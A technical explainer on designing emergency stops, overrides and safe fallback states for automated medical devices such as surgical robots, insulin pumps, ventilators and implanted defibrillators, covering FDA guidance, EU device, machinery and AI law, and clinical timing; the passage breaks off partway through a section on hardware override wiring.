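A device should detect unsafe conditions and have a procedure for dealing with them. The FDA gives the example of a drug pump that loses its sensor signal, alerts the user and falls back to a preset rate. To help the user intervene, the screen should show how much drug the pump gave in automatic mode, the patient's recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the pump should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise it could give another dose without accounting for that treatment.

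In fallback mode, nothing should hinder the user from safely taking over the treatment. The designer should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the device's settings. If a fallback mode depends on the user's response, the maker should verify that users can respond as needed.

The recommendation on taking over is worded for a device already in fallback mode, meaning it has detected its own fault. If the controller freezes without detecting a fault, the pump may keep running at its last rate while the screen stops responding. The FDA tells makers to analyse software failures and any single fault in the system, so a careful maker should find this case, but the FDA does not say that the solution has to be a switch outside the software.

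The FDA also recommends considering limits on what the device can deliver:

- an upper and a lower limit on the rate;
- a limit on the total over time, including drug that the body has not yet responded to;
- a limit on how fast the rate can change;
- a limit on how far the treatment may overshoot or undershoot its target.

For example, a controller that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air. The FDA guidance does not specify whether software or hardware should enforce this limit, so either design is consistent with it. A limit written into the control program can fail if the program does, in which case a gas mixer that physically cannot go below 21% would still protect the patient.

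A closed-loop device can hide the signs that someone needs to intervene. If a patient is bleeding internally, for example, a pump may keep blood pressure normal by repeatedly raising the dose of a drug that supports it. The alarm on the patient monitor then never sounds, and a nurse who sees only the normal pressure has no reason to press a stop button. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show the current and past dose, with alarms where necessary, and warn the user when it nears its limits, such as when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

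The FDA recommends that the device log its mode changes, the inputs to its user interface and the number of times a clinician intervened. After an injury, investigators could use the log to work out whether someone tried to take over and what the device did next. A stop that bypasses the software might not appear in the log unless the designer adds a sensor to record the press.

The FDA states that the guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning. The guidance does list what a maker should describe in a submission, including the model's structure, how the maker trained it and whether the patients in the training data resemble the intended patients. For anything further, the FDA tells the maker to discuss the design and test plan with the agency. The guidance has no separate recommendation on overriding a learned controller, whose errors can be harder to predict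 than those of a fixed formula.

A manufacturer unsure whether FDA reviewers will expect a hardware stop can ask them before building the device, through a procedure called a Pre-Submission. According to Agler, the FDA gives written feedback within 70 days, or five days before a scheduled meeting if that is sooner. The feedback applies only to that device.

### The draft guidance on surgical robots

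In September 2026 the FDA released draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should include in a premarket submission. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's article, says this appears to be the device centre's first formal guidance on the subject, more than thirty years after surgeons in California used a robot in a hip replacement. Intuitive, the largest maker of surgeon-controlled robots, reported more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*.

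The draft covers software-controlled robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots, although the FDA notes that some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. It also excludes remote surgery, where the surgeon's console is outside the operating room. A stop command from that console has to cross a network, and a person beside the patient may need a separate control.

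The draft's scope is unclear for some machines. A robot that mills bone to a surgeon's plan may count as autonomous and fall outside the draft because it does the cutting itself, or it may fall inside because a surgeon supervises it throughout. The maker of such a robot has good reason to ask the FDA whether the draft applies.

*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) gives a partial list of the 50-page draft's main topics, including system stability and delay, control of instrument motion and position, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity and training. Emergency stops and overrides are not listed separately, but a manufacturer looking for advice on stopping could start with the parts on system stability and motion control. The draft is not yet the FDA's settled advice, and even the final version will not be binding.

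Industry and patient groups commented on the draft in November 2026. According to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, they asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. RAPS does not list stopping or override among the main requests. Cybersecurity still affects both, since an attacker who controlled a robot's software could block any stop command that passed through it.

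### What the FDA is considering for autonomous devices

Agler's talk of 4 August 2026 gives an idea of how FDA staff think about autonomy. Besides errors that nobody can interrupt in time and users who lose track of events, the talk lists these risks:

- direct harm to the patient, such as uncontrolled bleeding or a wrong drug dose;
- clinicians who reject the device's actions and so lose the benefit of it;
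- a device that fails to adapt to unusual anatomy or to a change in the patient;
- clinicians who defer to the device even when it is wrong.

The possible mitigations Agler lists are human factors testing (tests of how people use the device), bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm. These are all ways of gathering evidence, not physical safeguards such as a stop circuit, a limit on force or an interlock. Testing can show that a device seldom makes a dangerous error, or that users notice one in time, but it does not give users a way to interrupt the device. The list is only a set of examples on a slide, so it does not show that the FDA regards hardware safeguards as unnecessary.

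The FDA has also asked for views on software agents, meaning AI systems that carry out several steps on their own and use outside tools. It did so in a discussion paper published in August 2026, which imposes no duties and is summarized in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asks how a maker should detect changes in another company's AI model that could affect the safety of its device. A stop circuit separate from the model would work the same way after an update, whether or not the maker detected the change.

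On 2 and 3 December 2026, the FDA held a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as exchanging experience and ideas that can support the agency's evaluation of benefits and risks. According to Medmarc, the programme included terminology, key technical considerations and future policy. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. A workshop cannot create a legal requirement, though the FDA could use what it heard in later guidance or special controls.

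FDA pages have begun to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026, so searches for these documents may need both terms.

The FDA is likely to issue more guidance soon. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that both topics are among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. According to Medmarc, a US health research agency is providing up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. The September draft excludes autonomous systems and robotic catheters, so it does not cover those stroke robots.

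### European device law

The European Union regulates medical devices under the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Unlike FDA guidance, it is binding. A maker has to meet the general safety and performance requirements in its Annex I, and for all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence. The maker can use harmonised standards, European standards the Commission has listed for this purpose. A device that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

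Several requirements in Annex I affect how a maker designs an emergency stop, although the annex does not mention one. The maker of a device with programmable electronics must adopt appropriate means to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk resulting from a single fault. A device that supplies energy or substances to the patient must be able to prevent or indicate a dangerous error in the amount, and must have suitable means to prevent, as far as possible, the accidental release of a dangerous amount.

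Annex I also sets an order of priority for controlling risks. The maker must first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms where appropriate, and only then rely on warnings and training. So if a better design could reduce the risk from a runaway motor in a drug pump, the maker can't rely only on a manual that tells nurses to unplug the pump.

The regulation puts a treatment device in Class III, the highest class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, as in closed-loop systems. A notified body therefore examines the design of an automatic insulin delivery system in detail and can question how the system behaves when its controller fails. However, the regulation does not require the notified body to insist on a hardware override.

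### The emergency stop in European machinery law

Article 1(12) of the Medical Device Regulation applies to medical devices that are also machinery and present a hazard covered by the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. These devices must meet the directive's safety requirements wherever those are more specific than the regulation's own. Machinery here roughly means an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. A surgical robot fits that description.

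For moving parts, the device regulation requires only that the maker protect patients and users against mechanical risks. The Machinery Directive is more specific, requiring one or more emergency stop devices, so it applies. In Europe, the maker of a surgical robot therefore has to fit an emergency stop unless an exception applies, whereas IEC 60601-1 requires one only under certain conditions. A robot without a stop could meet the international standard but violate European law.

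The directive does not require an emergency stop on machinery where one would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not make possible the special measures needed to deal with the risk. It also exempts portable machinery that a person holds or guides by hand, which would cover a hand-held bone saw.

The risk that stopping a surgical robot's arm could itself hurt the patient does not, on its own, fit either of the two reasons. The directive addresses that risk by requiring the emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, the stop must also trigger certain protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. The maker could therefore design the stop so that a grasper opens or an instrument backs out, if that is safer than freezing the arm.

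The first reason could apply to a slow, weak robot whose ordinary stop control already halts it as fast as an emergency stop could. But the maker would have to consider faults as well as normal use. If a software failure could disable the ordinary control, an emergency stop on a separate path would reduce the stopping time during such a failure, and the exception would be hard to justify.

The directive requires the emergency stop to be available and working at all times, whatever mode the machine is in, but does not prescribe how it is wired. The requirements on control systems add that a fault in hardware or software must not lead to a hazardous situation, and that nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. A stop button on a touchscreen that freezes with the main computer is very unlikely to meet these conditions. An independent hardware override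 is the most direct way to meet them, though a separate safety processor could also work.

How far the rule reaches depends on the device. The table gives the most likely reading for the running examples.

| Device | Does the machinery rule require an emergency stop? | What the device regulation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Yes, unless a stop would not lessen the risk | Protection against moving parts and single faults |
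| Radiotherapy accelerator | Yes for the moving treatment head and couch, with the same exception | Radiation exposure must be as low as the treatment allows |
| Insulin or syringe pump | Doubtful, because the main hazard is the dose and not the moving parts | Means to prevent or indicate a dangerous dose |
| Closed-loop ventilator | Doubtful, because the main hazard is the loss of breathing support | An alarm for power failure if the patient depends on outside power |
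| Implanted defibrillator | No, because it has no moving parts | Separate requirements for implants, none of which calls for a stop button |

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. References to the directive, including the one in Article 1(12), will then count as references to the regulation. The regulation keeps the emergency stop requirement and its exceptions.

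The new regulation also adds requirements for machines whose control systems have "self-evolving behaviour" and operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times to keep it safe. A surgical robot that kept learning during use would fall under this wording. It is less clear whether the wording covers a program that its maker trained once and then froze, like those in most surgical research. Correcting a machine is a form of override, but the regulation does not require separate hardware for it.

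### The "stop" button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Among other things, they must be able to override its output and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system in a medical device is high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if a notified body has to assess the device. A learned program that steers surgical instruments would almost certainly qualify. A robot that follows a milling plan with conventional code might not count as AI, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so two robots that make the same cut could fall under different rules.

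Article 14 allows a "similar procedure" in place of a stop button, and its measures apply "as appropriate and proportionate". It also refers to stopping the AI system, which is different from cutting the power to a motor. In the rabbit experiment, the surgeon could take back control of the arms from the learned program at any moment. That arrangement might satisfy Article 14 even if it ran through the same controller as the program and would fail with it. But a manufacturer would struggle to describe a halt as safe if the stop did not work during a foreseeable software fault.

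The article also fits some devices badly because it relies on an organisation, such as a hospital, to assign people to oversee the system. Someone who wears an insulin pump at home uses it for personal purposes and does not count as a "deployer" under the Act, so it is unclear who must be able to press the stop button. A safe halt for the pump would probably mean returning to a preset insulin rate, since stopping all insulin can be dangerous within hours.

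Article 14 does not yet apply to makers of medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties, including Article 14, would not apply to them directly. A maker planning a device for sale after mid-2027 has to check the current consolidated text of the Act for the start date and for whether Article 14 still covers the device. Neither proposal affects the machinery rule on emergency stops.

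### China

In China, the general safety standard is itself mandatory. The national standard, GB 9706.1-2020, took effect in May 2023 and adopts the 2012 version of IEC 60601-1 with some modifications. Its conditional requirement for an emergency stop on moving parts is therefore legally binding. Like the international text, the Chinese standard does not expressly require the stop to bypass the software.

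## Choosing what the device does when it is stopped

Under the standards and the law, the manufacturer decides what state a device should be in after a stop. Switching everything off is often unsafe, because the harm that the treatment was preventing starts to develop once the treatment ends. A ventilator that switches off leaves a paralysed patient without air, and an insulin pump that switches off leaves its wearer without insulin, which the body needs day and night.

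How quickly a stopped device endangers the patient varies by device. A patient whose bone-milling robot has stopped can usually wait while the team sorts out the problem, but a patient whose ventilator has stopped may have only a minute or two.

### A procedure for choosing the safe state

For each fault that could lead to a stop, the designer can work through four steps:

1. List the hazards of letting the device continue with the fault.
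2. List the hazards of stopping it, including those of a sudden change in treatment.
3. Estimate how quickly each hazard would harm the most vulnerable patient likely to use the device.
4. Compare those times with the time a person needs to notice the problem, reach the device and take over, and then choose what the device does.

There are five main choices for the last step, and a device can combine them:

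- Cutting power works if the patient can do without the treatment until somebody arrives.
- Holding position suits an instrument that is touching or gripping tissue.
- Withdrawing suits an instrument that is free of tissue and has a clear way out, but it needs working motors and position sensors.
- Continuing at a fixed dose suits a treatment that the patient can't go without, provided that the pump or valve still works.
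- Handing over to a person suits a situation that calls for judgement. The device still has to do something until that person acts, so a handover always needs one of the other four as well.

If a patient would come to harm two minutes after a machine stops, and the nearest nurse needs three minutes to take over, cutting power is unsafe and the machine has to keep some treatment going. If a faulty machine would cause harm faster than anyone can react, the designer needs an automatic limit or a protective stop.

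The same device can need different safe states for different faults. An insulin pump that has lost its glucose signal should keep delivering insulin at a preset rate, but one whose motor is running uncontrollably should stop. When someone presses an emergency stop button, the device can't determine from the press alone which fault they saw. Either the press must put the device in a state that is tolerable for every fault that might prompt it, or the device needs two controls, one that ends automatic control and one that ends delivery.

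The FDA notes in its closed-loop guidance that safe mitigations differ between patient populations, places of use and clinical workflows. A fixed dose that is safe in intensive care, with a nurse nearby, may not be safe in an ambulance or at home.

### The disconnected sensor

The FDA gives an example of a fallback in which a pump is delivering a drug under closed-loop control and its sensor comes loose. The pump cannot fix this itself, so it alerts the user and switches to open-loop mode, where it continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level without using any measurement.

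The user now has time to work out what to do. The screen shows how much drug the pump gave in automatic mode, why it left that mode, the history of the patient's vital signs and how to resolve the problem. The user can reconnect the sensor or adjust the dose by hand. Before resuming automatic control, the pump prompts the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that its safety limits account for it.

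Suppose the drug raises blood pressure. Such drugs can wear off within minutes, so cutting the power could cause a dangerous fall in pressure. Freezing the pump at its last rate could also be dangerous. A sensor that is coming loose may read too low before it fails completely, and the controller would respond by raising the dose. The frozen pump would then keep delivering too much. A predetermined rate avoids this problem, but it may be too low for a patient who has become sicker since somebody set it.

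Detecting the fault early therefore matters as much as choosing the rate. The review *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* places signal checks before the dosing decision, with alarms, fallback and clinician override supervising the whole process.

A handover may also be necessary when every part is working. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends that an intravenous fluid system alert the clinician to take over if the patient does not respond as expected, as a well-designed autopilot alerts a pilot. Continuing at a fixed rate would be a poor choice, because the lack of response may mean the patient is bleeding or needs a different treatment.

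### A robot holding tissue

Suppose a surgical robot has a grasper closed on the gallbladder when somebody presses the emergency stop. If the robot continued, it could tear tissue or burn the wrong structure within a second. The hazards of stopping usually develop more slowly and depend on whether the arm locks or goes limp.

If the brakes lock, the instrument stays where it is while the ventilator keeps moving the patient's diaphragm. The organs just below the diaphragm can shift by a centimetre or more with each breath, so a grasper locked in place pulls on the tissue it holds. This also happens when an arm holds tissue in normal surgery, but after a stop the surgeon can't ease the tension from the console.

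An arm that goes limp when stopped gives way if the tissue moves, and staff can push it aside by hand. However, its weight may drag the instrument across an organ unless the designer has balanced the arm. An arm that holds its position is therefore usually safer while an instrument is inside the body, as long as staff can release the brakes afterwards.

Designers have to decide separately what the jaws do after a stop. Opening them automatically would free the gallbladder, but if they were closed on a bleeding vessel, the bleeding would start again. Keeping them closed also becomes unsafe after a while. When surgeons clamp a kidney's artery to remove a tumour, they generally try to restore the blood flow within about 25 to 30 minutes, because the lack of blood starts to damage the kidney. If a robot kept such a clamp closed after a stop, the team would have only the rest of that time to restore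 the flow.

For most tasks, a stopped device should ideally hold its arm and grip in place, keep the camera picture on and switch off the cutting current. Switching off the current halfway through sealing a vessel can leave a weak seal that bleeds, but a surgeon who can see the bleeding has some time to deal with it, whereas current left on in the wrong place burns tissue immediately.

Staff then have to free the instrument. On da Vinci robots, they can open the jaws without motor power by turning a small wrench in the instrument's housing. The surgeon checks on the camera picture that the tissue is clear, and an assistant pulls the instrument out through its port. Automatic withdrawal would be faster but could tear an organ if the jaws were still holding it.

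### Intravenous anaesthesia

A closed-loop anaesthesia system can estimate how deeply a patient is asleep from the brain's electrical activity and adjust the flow of a drug such as propofol. The FDA warns that electrosurgery and other drugs can disturb this signal. If the disturbance makes the patient seem too lightly asleep, the controller gives more propofol, which can lower blood pressure and stop breathing within minutes.

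If the pump stops, the patient eventually wakes. The delay depends on the drug and on how long the infusion has run, because drug stored in muscle and fat flows back into the blood. Anaesthetists describe this with the context-sensitive half-time, the time the blood concentration takes to halve after an infusion of a given length ends. For propofol it is roughly 10 minutes after a short infusion and under 40 minutes after eight hours. For remifentanil, a painkiller that anaesthetists often give alongside propofol, the half-time stays at about 3 to 4 minutes however long the infusion has run.

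Many patients wake within about 5 to 15 minutes after a propofol infusion ends, and a lightly anaesthetised patient can wake sooner. If both pumps stop, the painkiller wears off first, so the patient may react to the surgery before waking. A patient who has also had a muscle relaxant may become aware but be unable to move or speak. The anaesthetist would then have to recognise the problem from the monitors and the pump's alarm.

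If the device loses the brain signal, the safest response is to deliver propofol at a fixed rate while the anaesthetist takes over. The rate has to suit the phase of the anaesthetic. The FDA notes that a system may use separate control algorithms for putting the patient to sleep, keeping the patient asleep and letting the patient wake. The high rate used to start an anaesthetic would be a serious overdose if it continued for an hour, and the correct fixed rate during waking may be zero.

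Cutting power is a reasonable way to stop an anaesthetic pump that is delivering too much, because an anaesthetist is normally in the room and has several minutes to give the drug by syringe or switch to an anaesthetic gas. The same stop would be much more dangerous if one person were supervising several operating rooms.

### Insulin delivery

Stopping an insulin pump does not remove the insulin it has already delivered. Rapid-acting insulin keeps lowering blood glucose for several hours, and in some people a mealtime dose acts for an unusually long time. *Suspension of basal insulin to avoid hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* (Boronat, Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) describes such patients, who had repeated episodes of low glucose several hours after a dose.

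Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, a typical figure for an adult, and a faulty pump gives three units too many. Those units could take the person from 180 mg/dL to 30 mg/dL, which is low enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. Pressing a stop button after the dose would not prevent this. The person would need sugar, or an injection of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

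A long interruption has the opposite effect. Pumps usually supply only rapid-acting insulin, so the wearer has no long-acting insulin to fall back on. Without insulin, glucose rises and the body produces acidic substances called ketones, which can build up and cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

Klonoff, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Moderate and Severe Hyperglycemia and Ketonemia*, combined eight studies in which researchers deliberately suspended insulin pumps in people with type 1 diabetes. After the first hour, glucose rose by an average of 37 mg/dL an hour. The average estimated times to each level were:

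| Level reached after insulin stops | Average time |
|---|---|
| Glucose of 300 mg/dL (moderately high) | 5.8 hours |
| Glucose of 400 mg/dL (severely high) | 8.5 hours |
| Ketones of 1.6 mmol/L (moderately high) | 8.0 hours |
| Ketones of 3.0 mmol/L (severely high) | 14.2 hours |

People vary considerably around these averages. Klonoff and colleagues also simulated 100 adults, and those with the largest rises reached 300 mg/dL in 4.75 hours, compared with 9.25 hours for those with the smallest. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents* gives a shorter estimate, that ketones may develop within 4 to 6 hours. The two estimates are compatible because ketones start to rise well before they reach a moderately high level, but a designer should use the shorter one for children. *Ketone production in children with type 1 diabetes* compared nights with and without automatic pump suspension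 and found that longer suspensions led to more mornings with raised ketones. Raised ketones were more common in children aged 4 to 9 than in those aged 10 to 14, even on nights when the suspension system was off.

These times explain why a suspension is acceptable only if it is short. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, pumps with a low-glucose suspend function stop background insulin for up to two hours if the wearer does not respond to the alarm, then resume at the programmed rate. If glucose rises by 37 mg/dL an hour, it would rise by about 75 mg/dL in two hours without insulin, which helps somebody who started too low. If the pump waited for a sleeping wearer to restart it, the suspension could last all night.

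When the sensor fails, closed-loop systems return to a preset background rate, the basal rate. The FDA's (2025) clearance of the software for Omnipod 5, an insulin pump worn on the skin, describes an Automated Mode, in which the software adjusts the insulin, and a Manual Mode, in which the pump follows a basal programme set by the user. Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology*, a summary of an earlier clearance, lists a third state, "Automated: Limited", which gives only basal insulin while the sensor is missing or warming up. The app displays this state after 20 minutes without glucose readings. *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus* reports that open-source systems, which people with diabetes assemble from published software, also return to the stored basal rate. It recommends frequent glucose checks in this state, because the system no longer corrects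 high or low glucose.

*Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* points out that a wrong preset basal rate can leave the wearer with persistently high or low glucose after the system reverts to it. A person who has relied on automatic control for a year may not have checked the preset rate in that time. The device could reduce this risk by comparing the preset rate with what it has been delivering and prompting the wearer to review a large difference.

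The device does not start a fallback when a sensor is wrong but still connected, so the wearer has to notice that the reading does not match their symptoms, check it with a fingertip blood test and switch to manual mode.

If the pump has failed, the wearer needs another source of insulin. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a set of UK guidelines, advises pump users to keep insulin pens for emergencies and notes that manufacturers can typically replace a pump within 24 hours. The pens are essential because ketones become severely high, on average, less than 24 hours after the pump stops. The UCSF Diabetes Teaching Center's *Ketones and Insulin Pumps* tells patients to check glucose and ketones after more than an hour without basal insulin.

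Insulin pump failures can put people in hospital. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* examined ten years of admissions at a Norwegian university hospital. Among 276 admissions of people already diagnosed with type 1 diabetes, pump failure caused 24, three of which involved automated pumps. The study does not count how many people used each kind of pump without trouble, so it can't show whether automated pumps fail more or less often than other pumps.

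### Ventilators

A closed-loop ventilator might adjust the oxygen supply using a sensor on the patient's finger. If the sensor falls off, the ventilator should keep ventilating the patient at fixed settings, because a patient who cannot breathe unaided would have only the oxygen left in the lungs and blood if the whole machine stopped.

A rough calculation shows how long that lasts. A resting adult uses about 250 mL of oxygen a minute, and the lungs hold about 2.5 litres of gas after a normal breath out:

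- On ordinary air, about 14% of that gas is oxygen, or 350 mL, which lasts less than a minute and a half.
- If the ventilator was supplying 50% oxygen, the lungs hold about 1 litre of it, enough for four minutes.
- If it was supplying pure oxygen, they hold about 2.2 litres, enough for nearly nine minutes.

Patients in intensive care often have much less time than a healthy adult. If disease has halved the volume of gas in the lungs and fever has raised oxygen use by half, the four minutes shrink to 80 seconds. This calculation leaves out the oxygen in the blood, which adds a little time, but blood oxygen also falls dangerously low before the lungs run out.

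Continuing ventilation can also be dangerous. Excessive pressure can tear a lung within a few breaths, so the ventilator needs a pressure limit that does not depend on the closed-loop program. Too much oxygen usually causes harm more slowly. It can damage a premature baby's developing eyes, for example, but this takes much longer than the few minutes in which a lack of oxygen causes injury. For a short fallback, an oxygen setting that is slightly too high is therefore safer than one that is too low.

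The safest stopped state for a ventilator is to keep delivering breaths at fixed settings and sound a loud alarm. If it can't do that, a valve should open so that a patient who can still breathe can draw in room air. A nurse, doctor or respiratory therapist then has to squeeze air into the lungs with a hand-operated bag. The bag has to be at the bedside, because taking a minute to fetch one could use up most of the time available.

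### Implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator can misclassify electrical noise or a harmless fast rhythm as dangerous and shock a patient who is awake. Such shocks are painful and can sometimes provoke a dangerous rhythm. But if the device is off when the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, quivering instead of pumping, the patient loses consciousness within seconds. Without chest compressions, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for each minute without a shock.

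Many defibrillators also act as pacemakers, so cutting all power could stop the heartbeat of a patient who depends on pacing. The safest stopped state keeps the pacing and suspends only the shocks. A clinician can put the device in this state with a magnet.

#### How the magnet works

The clinician places the magnet on the skin over the device, which is usually below the collarbone. A sensor inside the device detects the magnetic field. In older devices the sensor is often a reed switch, a pair of metal strips that touch when a magnet is near. *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* (Nadeem, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reports that a field of 10 gauss is enough to trigger some devices.

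When stopped, a defibrillator no longer treats fast rhythms but keeps pacing as programmed. A pacemaker typically starts pacing at a fixed rate and ignores the heart's own beats, so it doesn't mistake electrical noise during surgery for a heartbeat. Most patients tolerate fixed-rate pacing well, although in extremely rare cases a badly timed pulse can set off a life-threatening rhythm.

Most current defibrillators can deliver shocks again as soon as someone removes the magnet. A factory emergency stop instead leaves the machine disabled until a person resets it. Automatic recovery suits a defibrillator because a patient may not realise that it is disabled. Some Boston Scientific models have an optional setting that keeps shocks off after the magnet is removed. Nadeem and colleagues warn that this setting could be dangerous after accidental exposure to a magnet, but note that clinicians seldom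 turn it on.

The magnet does not always work immediately. Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025), in *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, connected 15 defibrillators and 8 pacemakers from five manufacturers to a heart simulator. They applied a magnet to each device after ending a session with its external programmer. Defibrillators from four manufacturers immediately stopped treating fast rhythms. All seven from Biotronik did not respond to the magnet for the first five to seven minutes and continued to deliver shocks. After eight hours under the magnet, the Biotronik devices also switched their shocks back on, while the others stayed inhibited.

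Kreimer and colleagues do not know what causes the delay, but they suggest that communication protocols or firmware may be responsible. If firmware can delay the response, the magnet is not a fully independent hardware override, even though a person can apply it without a screen or password.

Some devices respond little or not at all to a magnet. *Update on the perioperative management of cardiac implantable electronic devices* warns that a few pacemakers, mainly from Biotronik, do not switch to fixed-rate pacing, and neither do Medtronic's leadless pacemakers, which sit inside the heart. A trained specialist has to reprogram these devices before surgery that could cause interference. The team needs to know the exact model before relying on a magnet.

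#### Phones and other accidental magnets

People can operate a magnet-activated control by accident, because phones, watches, tablets and headphones contain magnets, some strong enough to suspend shocks at close range.

Nadeem and colleagues describe a study in which researchers held an iPhone 12 close to the implants of 164 patients. The phone caused clinically significant interference in 18.3% of them, but on average it had to be within about 0.8 mm of the skin. *Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Magnetic Interference by the iPhone 12* (Patel, Whitler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the phone did not interrupt treatment in any of 17 patients when placed over their clothes. That sample is small, but the clothing could plausibly explain the difference.

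In *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets*, Kamitani, Miyazaki and colleagues (2025) tested 13 heart devices outside the body. Tablets and laptops triggered the magnet response from up to 15 mm away, phones from up to 11.3 mm and household magnets from up to 7 mm. The risk is greater when the implant is in the abdomen, as it is in some children, because a tablet can rest directly against it. Kamitani and colleagues cite a Japanese survey of 2,411 abdominal devices that found 31 magnet events, about a third of them at school.

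Recommendations differ on how far a phone should be kept from an implant. Kamitani and colleagues consider 20 mm a safe margin, and *High-Fidelity 3D Stray Magnetic Field Mapping of Smartphones* recommends 25 mm for the iPhone 13 Pro, arguing that the usual 15 cm may worry patients unnecessarily. The FDA's *Magnets in Cell Phones and Smart Watches May Affect Pacemakers* keeps to 15 cm (six inches). One reason for some extra margin is that magnetic wristbands triggered a defibrillator from 20 to 24 mm away in tests by Nadeem and colleagues, who ran them after a watch strap made a patient's defibrillator beep at night. The longer distance is also easy to follow, as it mainly means not carrying a phone in a chest pocket or sleeping with a watch against the implant.

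The FDA considers the risk low and knew of no adverse events when it issued this advice. As of early 2022, Nadeem and colleagues also knew of no patient harmed in this way by a phone or accessory. They add that some devices stop recording heart rhythms under a magnet, so investigators could miss such a case. Harm would occur only if a dangerous rhythm began while the magnet was in place. That is unlikely during a brief exposure, but more likely if someone sleeps in a magnetic watch strap every night.

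### What the person taking over needs to know

The person who takes over often arrives after the device has already changed the patient's condition. An alarm that shows only "automatic mode off" leaves that person to work out the rest while time passes. In the cases above, the person needs to find out:

- what the device is doing now, such as holding its grip, giving a fixed dose or doing nothing;
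- what has already gone into the patient and is still acting, such as insulin from the last few hours;
- when the last reliable measurement was, and what it showed;
- what fault caused the change, and whether it could affect manual control too;
- how long the present state is likely to remain safe.

Devices seldom display the last item today, but a designer who has followed the procedure already has an estimate of it. For example, a ventilator running on its battery could display the minutes remaining.

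Some of this information has to be available without the device's main screen, which may have frozen. A printed card at the bedside can list the steps for freeing an instrument or ventilating by hand. Implanted devices have no screen. When a magnet suspends shocks, some Medtronic and Boston Scientific defibrillators sound a tone and Abbott's may vibrate, but other models give no sign. If a model gives no sign, a clinician should watch the heart rhythm on an external monitor and keep an external defibrillator ready.

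The times below assume an adult and are starting points for a designer's own analysis.

| Case | Safest stopped state | Time available | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot holding tissue | Arm and grip hold, cutting current goes off, camera picture stays on | Usually minutes, but much less if the patient is bleeding | Surgeon, with an assistant at the table to free the instrument |
| Intravenous anaesthesia | Fixed rate suited to the phase; pump off if it is giving too much | About 5 to 15 minutes to waking after propofol stops, sometimes less | Anaesthetist |
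| Insulin delivery | Preset basal rate if the sensor fails; pump off if it is giving too much | About 6 hours without insulin to reach 300 mg/dL, but ketones need checking after 1 hour; low glucose needs treatment at once | Wearer, parent or carer; nurse in hospital |
| Ventilator | Breaths continue at fixed settings; if that fails, a valve opens to room air | Roughly 1 to 9 minutes without breaths, depending on the oxygen supply and the lungs | Nurse, doctor or respiratory therapist with a hand-operated bag |
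| Implanted defibrillator | Shocks suspended, pacing continues, shocks return when the magnet is removed | No limit while the rhythm is safe; seconds to loss of consciousness if fibrillation begins | Clinician with a rhythm monitor and an external defibrillator |

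## Building an override that the software cannot block

The override has to put the device in the stopped state the designer chose, even if the main computer has frozen or is sending wrong commands. This requires a path from the button to the motor, pump or energy source that the main computer cannot block. It often also requires hardware limits that act automatically when a fault develops too fast for a person to respond.

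### From the button to the motor

On a robot arm, the override path usually starts at a button with two separate contacts that carry current while the button is up. Pressing the button forces both contacts open and interrupts the current, as a broken wire would.

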